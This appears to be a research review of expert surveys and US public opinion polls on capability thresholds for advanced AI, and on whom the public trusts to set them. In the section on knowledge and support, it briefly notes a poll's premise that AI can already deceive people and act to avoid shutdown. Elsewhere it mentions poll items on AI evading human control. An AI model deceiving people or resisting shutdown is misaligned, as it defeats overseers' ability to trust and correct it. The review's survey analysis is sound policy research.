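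Support for a pause depended on the wording. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses averaged +0.50, with the second-widest spread of answers in the survey. Support rose to +0.83 when the statement specified that the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and to +1.27 for red lines. Most of these specialists therefore seem to see a capability threshold mainly as a reason to add protections, with a pause as a fallback.

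That position depends on someone knowing which safeguards are adequate. Yet the experts also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (+1.13), and that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (+1.21). A person asked to accept a threshold would therefore be relying on judgements that experts consider uncertain.

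### Private-sector respondents

Schuett and colleagues compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else. These were the five largest gaps for which the statistical margin of error excluded zero:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny | -0.17 | +0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for models with openly available weights | -0.42 | +0.52 |
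| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | +0.50 | +1.33 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | +0.67 | +1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.08 | +0.70 |

On the first two statements, private-sector respondents leaned against a measure that the others supported. They favoured notifying a public body, but less strongly than the others did. They were also less concerned about the limits of current tests. This might reflect commercial interest or closer experience of the tests, but the averages can't show which.

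The comparison rests on only roughly 25 private-sector respondents, about 22% of the 116 who finished. Those who agreed to be named include staff of Google and Microsoft, but also people from consultancies and auditing firms, so the group doesn't represent frontier developers. The margins of error are also wide. The true gap on notifying a public body, for example, could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.35 points.

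### Whether thresholds are the right tool

These answers concern how to set thresholds well. The survey did not ask whether to have thresholds at all, and Schuett and colleagues concede that this omission may have made them seem desirable. The many questions about compute and capabilities may also have suggested that thresholds should focus on properties of the model. In written comments, a few respondents objected that the survey assumed risk rises directly with capability, and four said the fixed answers did not suit people who rejected its premises.

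The OECD expert group raised the same issue when it saw the early results. Some members thought thresholds suit cases where risk rises substantially beyond a certain point, as with speed limits, but may not suit others. If a model's danger grows gradually with its abilities, a threshold can still be useful, but it is harder to explain why it is set at one level rather than slightly higher or lower.

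Interviewers who asked a more open question found less agreement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about "red lines" for AI systems that help to build better AI, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A red line in this sense is closer to a capability threshold as defined here than to an outright ban.

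The researchers were divided on whether such limits were a good idea. A former employee of a frontier company defended fixed limits as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", but even supporters saw practical problems. One interviewee argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture. A score on a particular test is easy to check, for example, but a model might pass the test without being able to improve itself. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a problem, since a limit that comes too early could block useful work and one that comes too late would be useless.

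Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked directly. A researcher at a frontier company thought any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because models might pass it without much consequence.

These interviews don't overturn the survey, because Field and colleagues invited only 182 people, found some of them through personal contacts, and asked about a capability that is unusually hard to define. A threshold for help with nerve agents might have drawn fewer objections. Still, the difference between the interviews and the survey is a reason not to read high scores for well-designed thresholds as support for thresholds in general.

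### The open consultation

Alongside the survey, the organisers used the OECD's *AI Futures* page to invite comments on thresholds from "all interested parties" between late July and 1 October 2024. Participants had to log in and write answers to six open questions, and 45 did so. Two analysts then sorted the comments by theme.

Most of the discussion was about training compute. Twenty-five participants called it an imperfect proxy for risk, while 19 found it useful as a rough guide to capability. Twenty-six wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it at all. Nineteen suggested capability thresholds. Others proposed thresholds based on how and where a company deploys a system (14), on the probability and severity of harm (13), or on how autonomously a system can act (11).

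Twelve participants stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Fifteen proposed continuous monitoring and testing for systems that exceed a threshold, and 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability for them. These figures count only people who raised a point unprompted, so the 37 participants who did not raise public consultation did not necessarily oppose it.

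The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* was open to the public, but its participants don't represent the public. They found it through a policy blog, an email or LinkedIn, and they cared enough about a technical subject to write about it. The questions also assumed some knowledge. The first asked which publications people had found useful, and participants recommended 79 resources. Two of the three most frequently recommended papers had their lead authors among the participants. Yoshua Bengio also took part, as did Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who co-chairs the OECD expert group behind the consultation. At least three participants had also answered the expert survey.

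A random sample of 45 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Recruiting thousands more through the same channels would not make this group representative, because people with no prior interest in AI policy would still be missing. The comments contain almost no evidence about whether someone like the biology teacher in the earlier example would accept a threshold.

### How AI researchers' concerns compare with the public's

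*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares specialists' views with the public's, using a much larger survey that had no questions about thresholds. In the summer of 2024, the team invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and the sample covered 92 countries. The response rate was 7.6%, and the survey was available only in English. The data on public views covered only the British public and came from 2023 surveys. The team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

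Researchers and the British public differed most over the benefits of AI. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, whereas 36% of the public thought it would have none. Researchers also cared less than the public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions.

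This gap in expected benefits could affect where people would set a threshold, even if they agreed about the dangers. A researcher who expects large benefits has more to lose when a strict threshold delays a model, while someone who expects none has little reason to accept any added risk. This is an inference, since no respondent in either survey had to weigh benefits against risks.

The two groups agreed more about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three. Company thresholds mostly don't cover disinformation or data use. They partly cover cybercrime, but a person worried about having money stolen online may not be thinking of the large-scale attacks they address.

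O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, about 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning the danger that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention such risks get from the media and policymakers.

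The 3% figure is weaker evidence against thresholds than it may seem, because the question asked only for a single greatest worry. It didn't measure how many researchers consider a catastrophe plausible or would support a limit to prevent one. A further 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, which several company thresholds are meant to address. Some of those who mentioned malicious use may have had weapons in mind, but Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that few respondents described specific uses. The choice of specialists also matters. Field and colleagues recruited many of their 25 interviewees because they worked on self-improving AI, and 20 of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

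The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the larger survey's responses, found that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, which attributes people's doubts about a technology to a lack of knowledge. Researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning late in the process rather than at the start. Applied to thresholds, that preference would exclude the public from deciding how much risk is tolerable.

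## What opinion polls find about limits on the most capable AI

Most Americans polled about advanced AI want limits on it, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the alternative the pollster offers. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a recent example, reports a poll that the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, ran on 10 and 11 June. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels whose members had signed up to take surveys, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

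### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the overall results. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Under a "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until further research had proved the new ones safe.

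| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

As a group, the voters preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. 63% chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when standards were an option, so both supporters and opponents of a ban could cite an accurate figure. At least 42% of the sample must have picked the ban in one question but not in the other, so for many people it was a fallback. The institute similarly concludes that voters mainly opposed leaving AI unregulated.

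The wording made standards easy to choose, because that option came with two frightening outcomes and a promise of measures against them, but no mention of cost, delay or refused requests. The "no regulation" option would mean less regulation than there is now, since California already regulates large developers. The institute's report says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these three questions contain no argument against any of the options, though several others in the poll do.

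The ban is closer to a capability threshold than the standards are, because it would halt anything more capable than today's best systems. However, it doesn't specify which abilities are dangerous or who would decide that a system is safe. The standards option lists dangerous uses, but it doesn't specify the level of ability at which the safeguards would be required.

Another question included an option close to how companies set thresholds now, in which AI companies would write their own safety standards, follow them, and judge whether they had met them. Only 24% chose it, while 62% wanted the federal government to set clear standards and check compliance. The institute did not offer independent scientists as an option, so the answers are evidence against public acceptance of company-set thresholds but don't show that people would accept expert-set ones.

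Voters also preferred a required government review of the most advanced models to a voluntary one, by 65% to 22%. The question left out what would happen to a model that did badly, which is the part of a threshold that affects people other than the developers.

### How alternatives and formats change support

The institute's questions about data centres show even more clearly how much voters' answers depend on the alternative offered. It first asked voters to choose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and not allowing any new ones, and 57% would keep them out while 21% would allow them. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had safeguards, 38% would keep them out and 47% would allow them.

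The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes this as majority support for a data centre with safeguards, although the figure was only 47%. Support reached 73% only in a third question, where the alternative was a data centre without safeguards and voters could not refuse both. The safeguards also came with possible job protections, such as retraining for workers. Some of the 19-point fall in opposition may therefore be due to the job protections, which have little to do with limits on a model's abilities.

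The poll also used several question formats. Its highest figures came from three statements that voters could agree or disagree with:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch".
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and that Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed.
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

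The institute counts eight other questions about federal oversight. Five were forced choices, with support between 62% and 78%. The other three each gave arguments for and against a single proposal, then asked voters whether they supported or opposed it. In these, 71% backed a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, 65% backed a formal review process, and 59% backed testing by government experts.

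The higher figures may be due to the agree-or-disagree format, but those questions also covered different subjects and gave no opposing arguments. Few people have a reason to oppose an off switch with no drawbacks. The second statement also combined two claims, so a voter who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it could not answer accurately.

In the poll's closest comparison of question formats, support for a formal review process was 65% when voters could support or oppose it, and 68% when they had to choose between it and light-touch oversight. The second version also compared the review to the one for new drugs. The 3-point gap is well within the margin of error, whereas support for a ban on more powerful systems changed by 42 points when the question offered a different alternative.

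None of these comparisons is a clean experiment, because the same people seem to have answered every version of the question, and their earlier answers may have influenced their later ones. The AI Policy Institute says it tested some wordings on split samples, in which different people see different versions. But its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks the results down by group, lists almost the full sample for every version.

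### Party and age

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of the questions. Among Democrats, 82% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation and 88% supported the off switch, compared with 77% and 83% of Republicans. The parties differed more on the strictest policy, a ban, which 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred to no regulation. The institute's report gives the widest partisan gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the gap on a ban is 17 points. A chart heading in the report, that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, is also wrong, since 62% of them chose required review and 61% chose government-led standards. These are still majorities, so the parties do agree, but less than the report suggests.

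Age made more of a difference, especially on specific rules:

| Question | Ages 18–34 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 75% | 84% |
| A ban over no regulation | 64% | 74% |
| Required review over voluntary review | 50% | 74% |
| Support a formal pre-release review | 44% | 74% |
| Support a bill requiring safety tests | 46% | 83% |

The youngest voters wanted standards almost as much as the oldest, but they were much less keen on a formal review or the testing bill, and about a third opposed each. This age group had only 215 people, so the margin of error on each figure is roughly 9 points, assuming the weighting affects them as it does the whole sample. That is far too small to explain the 37-point gap on the testing bill. The gap suggests that support for limits in general is a poor predictor of support for a particular rule.

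Preferences also differed by race. Among the 185 Black voters in the sample, 41% preferred government-led standards and 40% preferred company-led ones, compared with 67% and 20% of white voters. The sample of Black voters is small, but the difference is a reason to be careful about claiming that the whole public wants the same rule-maker.

### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey that describes the AI in question in much more detail. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and through a panel. The institute published the results in the same month as its superintelligence statement.

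In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which would pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled human experts across many tasks, such as diagnosing patients and running scientific projects from start to finish. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and could improve its own abilities.

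The survey then measured how people thought each kind of AI should be developed:

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 34% comes from subtracting the 30% who said "never" from the 64% who gave either of the first two answers. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either technology as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette reports in its written summary that just under one in ten favoured developing expert-level AI under current conditions, but its detailed results show 17%.

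The most common position on expert-level AI was to wait for proof of safety. That is closer to OpenAI's Critical level, which halts development, than to the lower thresholds, which only add safeguards. Someone who wants to halt expert-level AI may have no view on how much laboratory help a weaker model can safely give.

The survey also asked people to rate several approaches to development one at a time. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, a similar share wanted rules like those for medicines, and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. But one of the three most popular approaches was to regulate AI like ordinary software, which normally reaches the market without the kind of testing medicines need. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported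 both. People can endorse incompatible policies when they aren't asked to choose, so these figures are weaker evidence than the answers in the table.

### Knowledge and support for limits

Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI systems can do and divided them into three groups by their scores out of 16. The more they knew, the more likely they were to oppose development under current conditions:

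| Score | Share of sample | Never, or not until safe: expert-level AI | Never, or not until safe: superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16) | 24% | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 45% | 49% |

This seems to contradict the "deficit model", the idea that public doubts come from ignorance, but the test partly measures awareness of risk. It also covered whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer was that it already can. People who had read about those dangers would score higher and might also want stricter limits.

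By contrast, people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and those who used AI often, were more open to unrestricted development and to a role for technology companies. High scorers were also older and more often college-educated than the others. The results therefore don't show that teaching people about AI would make them want stricter limits, let alone accept a particular threshold.

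### Earlier polls and evidence from Europe

Support for stopping the most advanced AI dates back to at least 2023. That September, Vox reported on a poll of 1,118 Americans that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute. In it, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. When told that limits on the power of AI models might put American companies behind China, 67% still wanted the limits and 14% disagreed.

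*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. According to the Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, 63% supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans and 69% supported a six-month pause in some AI development.

The 63% figure for the ban leaves out people with no opinion. If a fifth of the sample had none, 63% of the rest would be only about half of everyone. Pauketat and colleagues also left "artificial general intelligence" undefined because they wanted people's reactions to the term itself. The 2023 and later polls differ in their questions and ways of counting, so the recurring figures of 63% and 64% aren't enough to conclude that opinion has stayed the same.

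Pew, a non-partisan American research organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who do rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It has hardly moved since, even though the models have become far more capable, and was still 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Europeans also want some control over AI, though the evidence is much more general. GovAI, a research organisation, surveyed about 4,000 people online in the United States and Europe. In preliminary results published in February 2023, 91% agreed that AI "requires careful management" and 3% disagreed, compared with 83% and 5% in 2018. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues surveys, warns that these partial results may not be representative, and its summary of the survey does not break the results down by country.

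Nearly everyone can support careful management, even a company that opposes every proposed law. Answers to the question show that concern extends beyond one country, but not where Europeans would set a limit. The more specific results reported above come only from Americans.

### Sponsors, samples and wording

The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute sponsored the most detailed polls, and both have strong views on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's director told Vox in 2023 that technologists' power to set society's direction was "extremely undemocratic". Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to headline, so their claims need checking against the wording of the questions.

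Other polls suggest that the AI Policy Institute's sample was not unusually worried. In the institute's poll, 56% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned, compared with 52% and 9% in Pew's. Pew also offered the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. In a May poll, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans gave priority to protecting the public interest. These results support the institute's findings of general concern and modest partisan differences, but they don't show whether another pollster would get the same answers about standards and bans.

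The AI Policy Institute has repeated its question about standards, with similar results. In its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred safeguards and 6% preferred no regulation. Similar results in both polls are unlikely to be due to chance, but any bias in the question's wording would have affected both.

Polling only likely voters also leaves out many people who are exposed to the same risks. In the June poll, about a third of those who had not voted in 2024, or had backed a minor candidate, were unsure whether they preferred standards or no regulation, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 10% of Harris voters. A sample of all adults might therefore include fewer people with settled opinions.

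The AI Policy Institute did not define "smarter than humans" or "more powerful" for respondents, so two voters could disagree about whether a model that outperforms people in mathematics but fails at running a shop fits either description. The institute acknowledges that its off-switch question did not specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data centre, withdrawing access to a model or controlling the supply of chips. These measures would affect different people, and support for an off switch in general doesn't show which of them voters would tolerate.

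Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. AIMS provides a rare measure of this effect. In 2023, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. These figures add up to 108%, which is impossible if answers were consistent. If the tendency to agree was equally strong in both versions, real support was about 67%, halfway between the 71% who expressed support and the 63% who did not express opposition. A 4-point distortion would still leave a clear majority in support, and might explain part of the AI Policy Institute's 82% to 86%, but not most of it.

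Respondents can support a limit without losing access to a better model or having a harmless question refused, and this is harder to correct for. Some of the AI Policy Institute's questions mentioned slower innovation, and the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that Americans were receptive to arguments about slower innovation but still supported five proposals for domestic regulation. The experiments discussed later examine how far such arguments reduce support.

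Many people may not feel strongly about their answers to polls on AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can sincerely hold an opinion without making it a priority, but politicians may have little reason to act on it if it doesn't affect how people vote.

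### How close the questions come to an actual threshold

A poll question about whether people accept an expert-set threshold would need to include a level of ability, what happens when a model reaches it, and the role of experts in setting it. The table ranks existing questions by how many of these elements they include and how closely they resemble current thresholds.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of American adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. In a Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests.

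| Rank | Question | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? (Future of Life Institute) | 64% say never, or not until it is safe | Experts did not set the level, which is far above company thresholds |
| 2 | Should the law ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? (AI Policy Institute) | 63% against no regulation; 21% against standards | Specific dangers, and who would judge the proof |
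| 3 | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can control it? (AI Policy Institute) | 82% agree | A definition of "smarter", an outside judge and an alternative policy |
| 4 | Should the most advanced models have mandatory safeguards? (AI Policy Institute) | 78% against no regulation; 66% against a ban | The level at which safeguards become due |
| 5 | Should the government be able to block a risky system? (Verasight) | 80% support | The level of risk that would justify it |
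| 6 | Should independent experts test models? (Gallup) | 72% say yes | Any limit or consequence |
| 7 | Are you more concerned or excited about AI? (Pew Research Center) | 52% more concerned | Any rule at all |

The Future of Life Institute's question ranks first because it combines a fairly full description of the AI with a halt. The institute says the halt would be lifted once scientists agree that the technology is safe and controllable, which would give experts an important role. But the pollster, not the experts, chose the level at which the halt applies.

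Another survey addresses deference to experts more directly, although it doesn't mention thresholds. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted 57% of the focus in policy debates to be on science and 42% on the public's values. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the whole decision to experts. It fits better with letting the public decide how much risk to tolerate and having experts set the threshold accordingly, though respondents did not consider that arrangement.

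None of these pollsters directly asked people whether they would accept a threshold set by experts. A pollster could explain in ordinary language that a model must have extra safeguards once it can give a beginner substantial help with making a biological weapon. The pollster would also need to explain who chose that level, who decides when a model has reached it, and that the company may still release the model with safeguards, which will sometimes block harmless questions from people such as the biology teacher. Respondents could then say whether they would accept the threshold, want a stricter or looser one, or reject the arrangement altogether. The explanation would take about a paragraph, and Bryson Gillette's description of superhuman AI was already more than 150 words long.

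## Whom the public trusts to draw the line

Americans are much surer that someone should oversee the most capable AI than about who should do it. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults through a RAND panel in March and April 2025. They weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education and income.

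Respondents first rated how important it was for "a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. 78% gave a score of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. Other questions in the survey used a scale from 0 to 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). If this one did too, a 6 is only just above the midpoint, so the 48% is better evidence of strong feeling. Few people would object to a "responsible" overseer, and the question mentioned no drawbacks.

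The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government received moderate support.

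These results imply that at least about a fifth of the sample answered "none of the above". If only 20% had, the two partnerships would have shared more than 40% of the sample, and one of them would have come first. The partnerships' lead is also smaller when measured across the whole sample. If 30% answered "none of the above", the two together might have had little more than 35%.

Operating a powerful model is a different job from deciding when it is too dangerous. A respondent might trust a public-private partnership to run a model but want scientists to set its capability thresholds, and the survey did not offer scientists as an option. Sargent and colleagues asked about operating models because they thought people would find this easier to answer than an abstract question about governance. They also point out that some proposals would control AI by restricting who may operate it. These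 are fair reasons, but the answers are only indirect evidence of whom the public wants to set limits.

Support for multinational partnerships should also be read with some caution, since the phrase could mean a group of governments or global companies. Americans seem less keen on international control when pollsters ask about it directly. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of voters in a Fox News poll wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans opposed it. *AI Governance* (fathomai) describes a similarly even split over international coordination to slow the most advanced AI. Support fell when the question said that the United States would give up some control.

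### Who chose which institution

Sargent and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to people's choices when the others were held constant. The percentages below are changes in the odds, where the odds are the chance of choosing an institution divided by the chance of choosing "none of the above".

For each extra point people gave to the importance of oversight, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 23% higher, the US government about 12% higher, and private firms about 9% lower. The ratings had no clear relationship with choosing public-private partnerships.

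People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose every other answer over "none of the above", including a foreign government and no oversight. People who worried more about China leading in AI were more supportive of the US government and private firms, but not of either kind of partnership.

People with household incomes of $50,000 or more had over twice the odds of choosing each partnership as people with incomes below $25,000, but the two groups did not differ clearly in their support for private firms or the US government. Men were more likely than women to choose private firms or either partnership. Their odds were about two and a half times as high for private firms and public-private partnerships. Every older generation was more likely than Generation Z to choose private firms.

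### What "none of the above" means

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as meaning that respondents had no opinion or preferred not to give one. They conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about who should manage advanced AI. But the question was about trust, so people who trusted none of the listed bodies would also have had to choose "none of the above."

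Some evidence supports the researchers' reading. The survey had no "don't know" option, so people without a view had no other way to say so. The results on American leadership also fit. People who care about a subject are often readier to pick an answer of any kind, which is a likelier explanation than that caring about American leadership made people trust foreign governments. *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to an earlier AI survey report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, also treats "none of the above" as a form of non-response, though to a different question, and links non-response to inattention.

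Other results suggest that some people chose "none of the above" out of distrust. Respondents who cared most about oversight were less likely than others to choose private firms over "none of the above", and no more likely to choose a public-private partnership. If only people with no opinion had chosen "none of the above", those who cared most should have been more likely to choose almost any plausible overseer. Some of them probably thought private firms and public-private partnerships were unsuitable.

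In the Future of Life Institute survey described in the previous section, one in five people said they did not trust anyone for guidance on AI safety. The figure was 26% among those who scored highest on the test of what AI can do, so ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain the distrust. The question was about advice rather than who should set thresholds, but it shows that a substantial minority of Americans will reject every source when given the option.

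"None of the above" therefore probably combines indifference, uncertainty and distrust, and the survey can't show how much of each. People with no opinion might accept a threshold set by a well-explained institution, whereas people who distrust all the familiar institutions might first need to see it act independently. A future survey could distinguish these groups by offering "don't know" and "I don't trust any of these" as separate answers.

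### Government, industry or both

Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The industry came first in the Fox News poll only because the pollsters split government into the states, Congress and the president. Together, those three had 61%, close to the 62% who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's later poll. Most voters in both polls wanted a public authority in charge, but those in the Fox News poll disagreed about which one. A capability threshold set by Congress could disappoint many people who wanted their state to set it.

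Eight in ten of the same voters favoured careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Women and voters under 30 were especially likely to want caution, yet they tended to prefer that the industry monitor its own products. People who want caution don't necessarily want government control. Some may think that the companies understand their products best, or that whoever creates a danger should have to deal with it.

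The Fox News poll in May 2026 asked about each body separately. Balara reports that 54% of voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% thought the federal government should, and 39% thought state governments should. But people can assign responsibility to a body they don't trust. A voter could hold a chemical company responsible for its waste because she distrusts it, and still want someone else to set the pollution limits.

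Americans gave a similar answer in September 2026, when CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. They tended to doubt that companies would manage it responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

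Shared responsibility for a threshold could mean that the government decides how much risk is tolerable and companies work out the rest, or that companies write the threshold and the government enforces it, as in California. A person who wants both involved might accept one arrangement and reject the other.

Many of the people who want government involvement also doubt that it will work. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, based on a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May, reports majorities of sceptics at every age and education level. Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans. If trust in the regulator depends on which party holds power,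 support for a government-set threshold could change after an election even if the threshold did not. This scepticism is not universal, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes people in Southeast Asia as the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) comes closer to measuring whose decision people would accept. In June, Verasight asked 1,690 American adults who should have final authority when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. The government was chosen by 49% and the companies by 15%, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

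Far fewer people trusted the government's judgement. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the government at the time. More than half chose neither, even though the question began "If you had to pick". Some Americans therefore seem willing to give the government the final say without much faith in its technical judgement. The comparison is imperfect because Verasight's question was about Anthropic, while the other was about AI companies in general.

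### Scientists and independent experts

In polls that list independent experts as an option, respondents usually trust them more than companies, and often more than governments. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, and 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local governments, and 15% AI companies.

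Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the result is unflattering to AI companies. The sample is also large enough that chance can't explain the experts' lead. Still, fewer than half of Americans said they trusted the experts, the most popular group. The question covered decisions about AI in general and did not specify whether the experts would advise a government or make binding rules themselves.

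Bryson Gillette asked who should determine "whether and how" to develop advanced AI, which is closer to asking who should set a threshold because it allows for a decision not to proceed. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators second, independent scientific organisations third and the companies developing the technology fourth. According to the Future of Life Institute, about half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, and national regulators were only just behind the international scientific organisations.

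People's answers varied with their knowledge of what current AI systems can do. Those who scored high on the test ranked both kinds of scientific organisation at the top, while low scorers ranked technology companies first and so were the most favourable to an arrangement like today's.

Americans may also want experts for some jobs more than others. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey that asked separately about writing rules and testing models. For writing rules, 54% supported the government and 53% wanted companies to develop shared rules, with some respondents choosing both. Only 16% wanted each company to write its own. For testing, 72% wanted independent experts, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

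| Survey | Job | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make decisions about AI | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Vigers and Lall | Write rules | No figure | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% separately |
| Vigers and Lall | Test safety before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fox News | Regulate AI | No figure | 61% in total | 28% |
| Verasight | Have the final say in disputes | No figure | 49% | 15% |

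Results can be compared only within a row, because the pollsters used different questions and formats. Companies do best when respondents imagine them working together on rules, and worst when the question is about trust or final authority. Each developer currently writes its own capability thresholds, an arrangement similar to the one that only 16% supported in the Gallup survey. The specialists that Schuett and colleagues surveyed also rejected company control.

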